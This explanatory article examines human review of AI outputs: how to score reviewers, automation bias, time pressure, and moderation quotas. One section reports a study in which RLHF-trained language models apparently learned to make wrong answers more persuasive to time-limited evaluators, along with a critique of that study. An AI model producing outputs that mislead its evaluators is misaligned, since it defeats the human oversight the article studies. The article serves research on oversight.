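# Reviewer interface design and speed pressure in human oversight of model outputs

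## What a reviewer decides and how to tell whether the review works

In human review of AI output, a person checks what a machine has produced before anyone relies on it. The output may be a label for a training dataset, a diagnosis, an answer to a customer, or a command for a software agent to run on someone's computer. Companies use this review to catch mistakes. Lawmakers and ethics bodies around the world also call for it in high-risk settings, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

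Reviewers work, sometimes for hours, under conditions set by someone else. They may have a few seconds for each item, a quota for the shift, a single key that approves, a form already filled in with the model's answer, or extra typing to do whenever they disagree. Any of these can change how many mistakes they catch, how often they approve an item without examining it properly, and how much two reviewers agree. Measuring these effects requires a precise definition of what a reviewer decides and a score that a careless reviewer cannot do well on.

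### One review from start to finish

An item arrives in a queue, often with a suggestion, which is a machine-produced answer that the reviewer may accept or change. The reviewer looks at the item, and perhaps at other evidence, then approves or flags it, sometimes with a correction or a reason. The software records the response, usually with a time stamp, and shows the next item.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides this kind of oversight into monitoring (noticing and interpreting signs of a problem) and intervention (having the opportunity and means to stop or change the output). A review can fail at either point. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some operators accept outputs they doubt because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to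 be right.

Data labelling is a simple case. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables in turn, each with a number that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the number was right. In some versions of the task, workers who rejected a number also had to supply the correct one.

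In content moderation, the item is a post, image or video that a classifier or another user has reported. The moderator compares it with the platform's rules and decides whether it stays up. The "flaw" is a breach of the rules, and removing the post is equivalent to flagging it. Even when the screen shows no explicit suggestion, the moderator knows that the post has already been reported.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyses records of breast screening in England in which experts worked without a machine's suggestion. Two experts examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. Arbitration settles their disagreements. The national computer system stores every decision and who made it, and the trial that supplied the data also recorded the exact time. The median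 examination took 36 seconds.

The newest kind of review covers a model's actions. According to documentation from the AI company Anthropic, its programming agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user reads the proposed action in an approval prompt and allows or refuses it. Interactive sessions now start by default in a different mode, in which a second model reviews the actions instead, so users who want to review them have to turn that on.

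### Four possible outcomes

Whatever the field, a decision to flag or approve an item can turn out in four ways.

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer approves the item |
|---|---|---|
| **The item is flawed** | catch | miss |
| **The item is sound** | false alarm | correct approval |

The catch rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. These rates determine the other two in the table, since the miss rate is one minus the catch rate and the rate of correct approvals is one minus the false-alarm rate. The base rate, which describes the queue rather than the reviewer, is the share of all items that are flawed.

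Accuracy is a poor measure of review when few items are flawed. If 20 of 1,000 items are flawed, a reviewer who approves all 1,000 without looking is 98% accurate but has a catch rate of zero.

The opposite mistake is to test reviewers only on flawed items. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a memory test in which people see 25 faces they have studied and say whether they recognise each one. Somebody who always answers "yes" scores 100%, even if they remember none of the faces. A test with only flawed items would likewise reward reviewers for flagging everything.

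Filling in the table requires knowing which items were flawed, and in ordinary work nobody rechecks the approved ones. Breast screening is a partial exception because the cancer registry later records cancers found in women whose screening result was clear. Among the 1,069,566 women whom Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screening found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 women had a cancer that was found through symptoms within three years. This gives a catch rate of about 81% for the whole procedure, including both readers and arbitration. The figure is approximate because a tumour that caused symptoms in the third year may not have been visible at the time of the mammogram, and the registry has gaps, for instance where a woman has moved abroad.

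### Sensitivity and decision threshold

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of item from their readiness to flag an item. Langer and colleagues apply it to people who monitor AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, strong or weak. Flawed items give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so a sound item sometimes looks suspicious and a flawed one sometimes looks fine. Plotting the strength of the impressions for each kind of item gives two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer flags an item when the impression exceeds some threshold.

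Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the reviewer's cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. With H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets them out, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A proportion of 0.16 becomes roughly −1, 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes roughly 1. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

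Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each check the 1,000 items. A catches 80% of the flawed items and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. For A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. B catches 60% of the flawed items and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones, so d′ is 2.13 and c is 0.81.

| | Flaws caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
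| Reviewer A | 16 | 98 | 89.8% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Reviewer B | 12 | 29 | 96.3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | – | – |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, but A has a lower threshold for flagging. If the purpose of the review is to catch flaws, ranking the three reviewers by accuracy puts them in exactly the wrong order. A catches four more flaws than B but raises 69 more false alarms, so A's threshold is better only if missing a flaw is more than about 17 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

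Measuring d′ and c separately also helps a manager see what to fix. If d′ has fallen, reviewers have become worse at distinguishing good items from bad ones, and they may need more time or better evidence. If only c has changed, they can distinguish items as well as before but have changed how much doubt they tolerate. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, seems to be largely a change in c.

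*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a shift in the threshold for flagging errors, though its reviewers were language models, not people. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. The models were always shown customer reviews that exposed the error. The researchers varied whether each customer review named its restaurant and how much the models were told about how the recommendation was made, from nothing to a long list of supposed checks. Across the five models, the catch rate was 99.3% with no account of the process and 100% with the most detailed one. False alarms also rose, and in the most susceptible model they went from 58% to 96% of the correct recommendations. Naming the restaurants sharply reduced this effect but did not remove it. An accuracy score alone would have shown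 a drop in performance, but not that the models were rejecting too many correct recommendations.

Both formulas assume bell curves of equal width, which real data often contradict. They also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is not finite there. The usual fix, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recommends for occasional use, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/N and a rate of 1 with (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of items of that kind. This does little harm when there are equal numbers of flawed and sound items, but it can mislead badly when there are 20 flawed items and 980 sound ones. The reviewer who approved everything then gets an H of 0.025 and an F of about 0.0005, and hence a respectable d′ of roughly 1.3, even though approving everything shows no ability to tell flawed items from sound ones. When a queue has few flaws, it is safer to look at the catch rate first.

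### Agreement between reviewers

When nobody knows the right answers, organisations often measure agreement instead. They give the same items to two reviewers and count how often the decisions match. This raw agreement is high even for reviewers who approve items without checking them. Two people who approve everything agree 100% of the time, and two people who each flag 1% of items at random still agree on 98% of them, because both approve nearly every item.

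Cohen's kappa is a statistic that tries to remove the agreement one would expect from chance. Westover, Westover and Westover (2024), in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, give it as

κ = (Pₐ − P꜀) / (1 − P꜀)

where Pₐ is the raw agreement and P꜀ the agreement that two people would reach if they kept their own overall rates of flagging and approving but assigned the answers at random. For the two random flaggers, Pₐ and P꜀ are both 0.98, so kappa is 0. For the pair who approve everything, both are 1, and kappa becomes zero divided by zero, which has no value.

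Kappa can be low even for good reviewers when flaws are rare. Suppose two careful reviewers each flag 20 of the 1,000 items, 12 of them in common. They disagree on 16 items, so they agree on 98.4%, yet their kappa is only 0.59. If they disagreed on 16 items but each flagged half the queue, kappa would be 0.97. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it arises when one outcome is very common or at least one rater favours one answer. Westover and colleagues object that experts may mark nearly everything alike because nearly everything is alike, and that kappa doesn't reflect their skill in recognizing this.

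The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative that assumes people guess only on hard items, and Westover and colleagues correct a bias in it. But both versions have a serious problem for review queues, because they give the two random flaggers a score of about 0.98. A formula that uses only the two sets of answers cannot distinguish experts who have checked a nearly clean queue from people who have not checked it.

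Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between labellers may overstate quality when they have all seen the same machine suggestion, because they can all copy the same error. Measuring agreement is most useful for finding unclear instructions and difficult items. It is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch unless some items have known answers.

### Automation bias, anchoring and rubber-stamping

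Three terms for what goes wrong in reviews often pass for synonyms, though they describe different things.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, define automation bias as the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence available to the person contradicts it. They describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. 75% of the pilots complied, although the cockpit instruments showed otherwise, while only 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. Without the traditional-checklist group, we could not tell how much of the error came from the automation. They also distinguish people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who know of it and follow the machine anyway. The error can also be an omission, as when a pilot overlooks a drift in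 altitude because no alarm has sounded.

Time pressure makes it harder to say which errors count as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept, since the person had no real chance to check. Yet the earlier research they summarise lists workload and time limits among the conditions that influence automation bias. If a reviewer has five seconds and the contrary evidence takes thirty to open and read, that evidence is hardly available, even though it is on the computer. Training that reviewer to resist bias will not help much, but a longer time limit might.

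Anchoring occurs when seeing an answer first moves a person's own answer towards it. The first answer can come from a person or a machine, and it can influence even someone who rejects it. For example, someone who would have given an essay 4 out of 10 on their own might reject another person's score of 8 but still give the essay 6.

Rubber-stamping means approving items without examining them closely enough for a flaw to change the decision. Boredom or a quota is enough to cause it, even when the reviewer doesn't trust the machine. The EDPS similarly contrasts meaningful oversight, which improves the system's decisions, with "a merely procedural formality, or symbolic gesture".

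The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report names a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor. It also describes large gaps in the evidence on how AI affects people's autonomy, including little access to records of real use and few studies that follow people over time. It is therefore reasonable to expect some automation bias in a new review queue, but not to assume it will be the same size as in a laboratory task with a different interface.

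A high approval rate alone proves none of the three. In the queue with 20 flaws, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of the items, but so does a person who flags 20 at random and on average catches fewer than one flaw. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. The company says most of these are probably for safe commands, and it ran a separate experiment with planted dangerous commands to measure what people catch. To show automation bias, an experiment has to compare reviewers who see a wrong suggestion with reviewers who don't, and both groups need access to the evidence against it. To show anchoring, it has to give different groups different first answers to the same item. Fast decisions are not proof either. The English mammogram readers took a median of 36 seconds, and their programme still found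 about four in five of the cancers on record.

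## What happens when reviewers get less time for each item

The mammogram readers worked at their own pace and chose to spend 36 seconds. For many reviewers, a countdown, a target or the length of the queue determines how long they can look. People generally make more mistakes when they have to answer faster. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes this pattern in insects, rodents and primates, and says few behavioural effects are as widespread. How much accuracy reviewers lose depends on how much time they had to begin with and whether they have already seen a machine's answer.

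### How evidence builds up during a decision

Psychologists often explain the trade-off with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence over time. The evidence so far can be pictured as a marker that starts halfway between two lines, one for "flag" and one for "approve". Each new piece of evidence moves the marker a little, on average towards the correct line, but noise also pushes it back and forth. The person answers when the marker reaches a line, and answers wrongly if noise has carried it to the wrong one.

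The drift, v, is the marker's average speed towards the correct line. It is higher when the evidence is clear or the person reads it well. The bound, a, is the distance from the starting point to either line, and represents how much evidence the person wants before answering. The amount of noise is s. In these symbols, the formulas in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* become:

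accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. Decision time excludes the time a person needs to perceive the item and press a key.

People under time pressure mainly settle for less evidence before deciding. *The samplr package* summarises research showing that changes in the bound, the amount of evidence required for a decision, account for most of the trade-off between speed and accuracy, followed by changes in the time spent outside the decision and in the drift.

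Suppose that s is 1 and av is 1.5. Accuracy is then 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. If the reviewer halves the bound, av drops to 0.75 and the mean decision time falls by about 65%. Accuracy falls to about 82%, which means nearly four times as many errors for the same number of items.

| Bound | av | Accuracy | Mean decision time (starting case = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 3 | 99.8% | 220 |
| Starting case | 1.5 | 95.3% | 100 |
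| Halved | 0.75 | 81.8% | 35 |
| Halved again | 0.375 | 67.9% | 10 |

Early cuts to a generous time allowance reduce accuracy only slightly. Going from the top row to the starting case saves more than half the time and loses fewer than five points of accuracy. The next cut saves less time and loses more than 13 points. A manager who has shortened the time per item once without visible harm could easily make the mistake of expecting the same result from another cut.

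A fall in the sensitivity measure d′ after a cut in time doesn't mean that reviewers have lost skill. When d′ is calculated from finished decisions, it depends on both the quality of the evidence and how much of it people gathered before they answered. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* describes drift as analogous to d′, since both reflect the quality of the evidence. But halving the bound in the example lowers d′ from about 3.3 to 1.8 without changing the drift.

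Researchers built this model for decisions that take about a second, such as whether a string of letters is a word. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists its main assumptions, including that evidence accumulates continuously, that the decision has a single stage and that the parameters stay constant throughout. By contrast, checking a CT scan or a long written answer takes several steps, such as scrolling, opening a source, looking for a passage and comparing it with the claim. Under a deadline, the reviewer may skip one of these steps. A reviewer who doesn't open the source can't catch a flaw that only the source reveals, however carefully they read the rest. The percentages in the table are a guide to the shape of the trade-off, but they can't predict the error rate of a real queue.

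### Radiologists reading at double speed

A pilot experiment published in 2015 tested how hurrying affected five radiologists on a long and difficult task. The researchers first timed each radiologist to find their normal pace. Each then read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at that pace, and 12 others of similar complexity at twice the speed. The group made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed.

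The difference is large, but the experiment was small. The p-value of 0.032 comes from a test that treats the 60 readings at each speed as independent, even though they came from five radiologists and a pool of only 53 scans, so the real uncertainty is greater. The count of misses also doesn't show whether the radiologists' sensitivity fell or their threshold for reporting a finding rose.

Records of ordinary work give a weaker result. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, examined 5,191 bowel scans that seven radiologists at two British hospitals had checked for cancer and polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. They could estimate the reading time for 4,862 of the scans from the gap between one signed-off report and the next, excluding gaps shorter than five minutes or longer than an hour.

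Radiologists who spent longer on the scans they judged clear found more polyps. Each 16% increase in time was associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate. Speed had no clear relationship with the share of positive findings that later tests confirmed. These figures come from thousands of scans, but the comparison has only seven data points, one for each radiologist. The detection rate is the share of all scans that led to a confirmed polyp or cancer, so it doesn't measure how many the radiologists missed.

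The same records show detection falling over the day. Radiologists found a confirmed polyp or cancer in 12.3% of the scans they read first and in 7.6% of those they read fifth or later. Obaro and colleagues found this decline at both hospitals, although radiologists sped up at only one, from about 20 minutes per scan to 16, and kept a steady pace at the other. Faster reading therefore can't explain all of the decline, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

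A study at a London teaching hospital found no link between reporting speed and errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes how the radiologist Stefan Lazic collected 57 reports in which the reader had apparently overlooked something. He compared each with a report by the same person on a similar scan at a similar time of day. The CT reports with errors took 25.8 minutes on average, and the others took 25.0. For X-rays, the times were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. However, there were only 27 CT errors, and the times varied so much between scans that the study could have missed a real difference of several minutes. The times also include any interruptions.

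Radiologists disagree about what such results mean. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports on a review of the question by Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin. According to the review, some radiologists argue that specialist training and familiarity make people both faster and more accurate, while others argue that pressure to produce more leads to inattention and missed findings. Muroff and Berlin criticise the published experiments for using few radiologists and few scans, and conclude that speed of interpretation does not influence accuracy. Their criticism does not support that conclusion, because experiments too small to establish an effect are also too small to rule one out.

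### Fast readers and hurried readers

One camp is largely talking about people who are fast because they are skilled, and the other about people who are fast because someone is rushing them. In the drift-diffusion model, skill changes the drift and time pressure changes the bound. If training doubles a radiologist's drift and the bound stays the same, accuracy in the earlier example rises from 95% to 99.8% and the decision takes 45% less time. If a manager's target instead leads the radiologist to halve the bound, accuracy falls to 82% and the decision takes 65% less time. Someone who saw only the reading times could not tell whether the radiologist was skilled or rushed.

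*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy* points out that neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability, because people differ in how they trade one for the other. This makes the colonography result hard to interpret. If the best radiologists were also among the fastest, their skill would hide some of the harm from hurrying. If the slower ones were more diligent in other ways, the result would overstate the benefit of extra time.

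Comparing reports by the same person, as Lazic did, controls for differences in skill but not for differences between scans. Difficult scans take longer and lead to more mistakes. In the example, halving the drift without changing the bound gives the same 82% accuracy as hurrying, but the decision takes 40% more time. A set of missed findings probably includes some that the reader rushed and others that were hard to see, so the average reading time could look normal.

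The small experiment is more relevant than its size suggests for someone deciding how many items a reviewer should handle in an hour, because it changed the speed and compared what the same people did at different speeds. The larger datasets describe people who mostly worked at speeds that suited them and the scan.

### When a hurried reviewer also sees the machine's answer

None of those radiologists had a machine's answer in front of them. In the drift-diffusion model, one way to represent a suggestion is as a head start, with the marker beginning closer to the line that the machine favours. If x is the starting position, and is negative when the head start favours the wrong answer, the chance of ending at the correct line is:

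(1 − exp(−2v(a + x)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4av/s²))

If a machine wrongly passes a flawed item and its verdict starts the marker a quarter of the way towards "approve", a reviewer with av at 1.5 still catches the flaw 90% of the time, compared with 95% without the suggestion. Halving the bounds leaves the shift the same size, but it now covers half the distance to "approve". The catch rate falls to 56%, compared with 82% for an equally hurried reviewer who saw no suggestion. The size of the shift is invented, and real reviewers may use suggestions differently, but the example offers a plausible reason why advice that hardly affects a patient reviewer could mislead a hurried one.

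*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang et al., 2020) varied how long people had to think about an AI's prediction. In the study, 47 online workers used ten facts about each student, such as weekly study hours and past failures, to judge whether the student would pass or fail a class. The workers practised on 15 cases and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on screen, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. In eight cases, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction.

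People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the remaining cases, disagreement stayed close to 10% whatever the limit, so the shorter times had not just made people answer at random. The estimated effect of time is imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes hurried people would have made without it. The workers also had to wait until the time ran out before moving on, whereas reviewers in a real queue can usually finish early and may not use a longer limit.

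*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) included people who worked without AI. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one (worth half a mark) 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

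In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had timers on the screen, including one that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero, but nothing happened if they kept going. Some people saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. Another group, omitted from the table, got a mixture.

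| | Accuracy without / with timers | Seconds per puzzle without / with timers | Followed the AI when its answer was wrong or inferior, without / with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| AI's answer shown with the puzzle | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

People working alone lost 15 points of accuracy when the timers were on. With the AI's answer beside the puzzle, they lost only three points and finished in little more than half the time, but the rate at which they followed poor advice rose from 41% to 59%. Accuracy scores hid this rise because copying the AI loses no marks on the 60% of puzzles where it is right, and only half a mark on another 20%. If the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, the rise is more important than the small loss of accuracy.

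In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They were not significantly more likely to follow poor advice under time pressure. People who had worked through a timed block kept up much the same pace when the timers disappeared, which may help explain the result. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that participants had learned a quick way of doing the task and stuck to it. If reviewers do the same, switching off the countdown for a few important items won't be enough to make them slow down.

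Both experiments used members of the public on unfamiliar puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. Both times, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

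To measure automation bias, the researchers counted cases in which an expert first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. But in those cases, the final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, missing by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown.

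Neither result is firm. With so few cases, a real increase from 7% to 10% could easily have gone undetected. The difference in error size is less than one and a half times its standard error, so it could also be due to chance. Some reversals may have had little to do with the AI, because experts who repeat an estimate after two weeks don't always give the same number, and nobody repeated the task without the AI. Everyone also worked both with and without the countdown, so if pathologists carry a hurried pace from one block to the next, as the puzzle-solvers did, that would have made the two conditions more alike.

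There is better evidence that the countdown made the experts rely more on the AI in general. Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far each estimate moved towards the AI's prediction, on a scale from 0 for no movement to 1 for full adoption. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference. The AI was useful overall. With the countdown running, it reduced the experts' average error from 15.3 points when they worked alone to 12.2.

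Time pressure can make people rely on an AI more or less, and Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found each effect. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, saw the AI's advice and then could change their answers. Giving people less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the AI. Giving them less time to revise it usually made them rely on the AI less, perhaps because changing an answer also takes time. Under a deadline, people seem to favour whichever answer is easiest to give, which is the AI's answer only if they see it before giving their own.

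Rosbach and colleagues also point out that hospital pathologists seldom face a countdown. Their time pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, which lets them spend less time on easy images and more on hard ones. A fixed limit for every item prevents this, so results from countdown experiments may not apply to reviewers who have a daily total to reach.

### Time limits and persuasive answers

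In all these experiments, the machine's mistakes were either accidental or planted by the researchers. A model might also learn to make mistakes that people fail to notice in the time they have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models of that period, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. An automatic scorer usually stands in for the people during training, as it did here.

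Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the model's choice and its argument. For the programming task, 10 students had 10 minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

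The training barely improved the models' answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. The share of wrong reading answers that the evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65% with one automatic scorer and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Lack of effort does not explain the change. The readers used all three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Some of its faulty programs passed all of those tests.

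Three minutes was too short for most people to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and would take around a quarter of an hour. The evaluators had to skim for relevant lines and judge the argument largely on how it sounded. Because they all worked under the same limits, we can't tell from the experiment how many more errors they would have caught with an hour.

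A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the training half of the experiment. They found that the code had cut the passages very short, and that in 86 to 88% of the examples the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The code also gave the automatic scorers none of the passage. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound right without having any way to learn to answer correctly.

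Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups, using the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the scorer's rewards rise while correctness fell. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Inputs had also been shortened in roughly a third of cases in the programming task, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect there.

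Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they deliberately withheld the passage from one scorer to imitate human supervisors who don't have time to check a long source for every answer. That may well describe some labelling work, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. The experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Its human results are less affected, because the evaluators approved more of the wrong answers once the arguments became more persuasive, while using all the time they had.

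### Saving time without rushing every item

Few organisations can give every item as much time as it might need. Rastogi and colleagues proposed dividing the available time according to how confident the AI is about each item. They showed mathematically that if extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence items and never raises it on high-confidence ones, the best plan is to give the low-confidence items as much time as possible and the others as little as possible.

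Giving reviewers less time when the AI is confident is questionable. It helps if the AI is nearly always right when it is confident, because extra time then mostly gives people a chance to reject correct answers. But it also means that the AI's confident mistakes get the shortest check. Rastogi and colleagues recommend a minimum time for every item in case the AI's confidence is misleading. They also tested the plan with people, who had 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 for the rest. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, although people who knew the AI's confidence were better at rejecting its wrong answers when that confidence was low.

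Another approach is to make the evidence quicker to find. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked AI answers using only a PDF with people who had one of two tools that automatically supplied supporting information. The PDF-only group took longer and reported a heavier workload. The analysis found no sign that either tool lowered overall accuracy. In drift-diffusion terms, the tools may have raised the drift, whereas a countdown lowers the bound.

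Extra time may also help less when people can use a language model. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with sufficient time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than people who were short of time. Among those with sufficient time, however, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness, while people without one scored 44%. The difference was modest and appeared in only one of the three measures. People with constant access to the model may have paid less attention to whether a source was credible, even though they had time to check.

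## Quotas, accuracy scores and session length

Unlike reviewers who face a countdown, those with a daily quota can save time on easy items and spend it on hard ones. Whether they do depends on what their employer measures and pays for.

### How employers manage the pace of moderation

*Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes the usual measures of moderators' speed and accuracy. The software logs how long a moderator takes over each decision, known as the review time or handling time. Managers follow the average, or the share of items that exceed an agreed target. To measure accuracy, another moderator or a specialist rechecks past decisions, and the error rate is the share they judge wrong. This rechecking takes more staff time than logging handling time.

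*Engineered precarities* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, says that data workers and moderators commonly have to meet both volume and accuracy requirements, with little tolerance for mistakes. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they make decisions. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that these moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which allows about 19 seconds per item without breaks. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), by the same researchers, adds that employers expect at least 95% accuracy under rules that keep changing.

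Pay can depend on the same figures. For *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed nine people who had moderated TikTok videos in Colombia for the outsourcing company Teleperformance. One had a target of 900 videos a day, with about 15 seconds to view each. He worked seven hours a shift, excluding breaks, which allowed 28 seconds per video, so the 15 seconds presumably excludes the time spent choosing a rule and loading the next video. If he met his targets for productivity, timekeeping and accuracy, he could earn up to 300,000 pesos a month on top of his salary of 1.2 million, but he usually earned close to the basic salary. He received a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance" after reviewing only 700 videos in one shift, and such a notice rules out the bonus for that month. TikTok and Teleperformance did not answer the detailed allegations, but both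 said they were committed to their workers' wellbeing.

### What these targets reward

A moderator who reviews 1,500 items a day can make 75 errors and still meet a 95% accuracy target, even if all the errors fall on the difficult cases. Suppose 100 of the items are hard and the rest are easy. A moderator who gets every easy item right and decides the hard ones by coin toss will make about 50 errors and score about 96.7%.

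Moderators rarely benefit from taking a closer look at a hard item. At 19 seconds per item, an extra minute on one doubtful post uses up the time for three others. If that minute raises the chance of a correct decision from 70% to 95%, the expected gain is 0.25 correct decisions out of 1,500. A moderator below the accuracy target has some reason to spend the minute, but one safely above it gains more from giving the quickest answer a supervisor would accept.

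A single accuracy score also counts a missed threat of violence the same as a wrongly removed joke. TSPA points out that when a post may signal imminent physical harm, a platform might accept several wrongful removals to avoid one miss, even though its overall score would fall.

The accuracy score also depends on the auditor, because in practice a decision counts as accurate when the auditor agrees with it. Suppose 100 posts each contain a word that the software lists as suspect, and 30 of them break the rules. The auditor, who is also rushed, removes those 30 and 50 of the harmless posts. A moderator who reads every post in context and always decides correctly would score 50% against this auditor, while one who removes every post with a listed word would score 80%.

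| | Correct decisions (of 100) | Decisions that match the auditor's (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each post in context | 100 | 50 |
| Removes every post with a listed word | 30 | 80 |

The careless moderator gets the better score, although an auditor who made no mistakes would give the careful moderator 100 and the careless one 30. A moderator who wants the bonus therefore has to predict the auditor's decisions, which match the right answers only if the auditor is reliable.

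Chatterjee and colleagues saw some of these shortcuts when they watched moderators work over shared screens. One moderator needed two steps to remove a post or end a live stream, but four to make a post less visible. To save time, she skipped posts that the system had marked for reduced visibility, so impersonations and similar content often stayed up until a colleague dealt with them. Another followed her supervisor's instruction to remove words that the software had highlighted without considering the context herself. Over time, moderators also condensed long guidelines into short lists of clear violations that they could apply quickly.

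The University of Queensland reports that moderators on some platforms tended to remove problematic posts altogether because reducing their visibility took twice as many steps. A quota can therefore lead to too many removals on one platform and too few on another, depending on which action is quickest.

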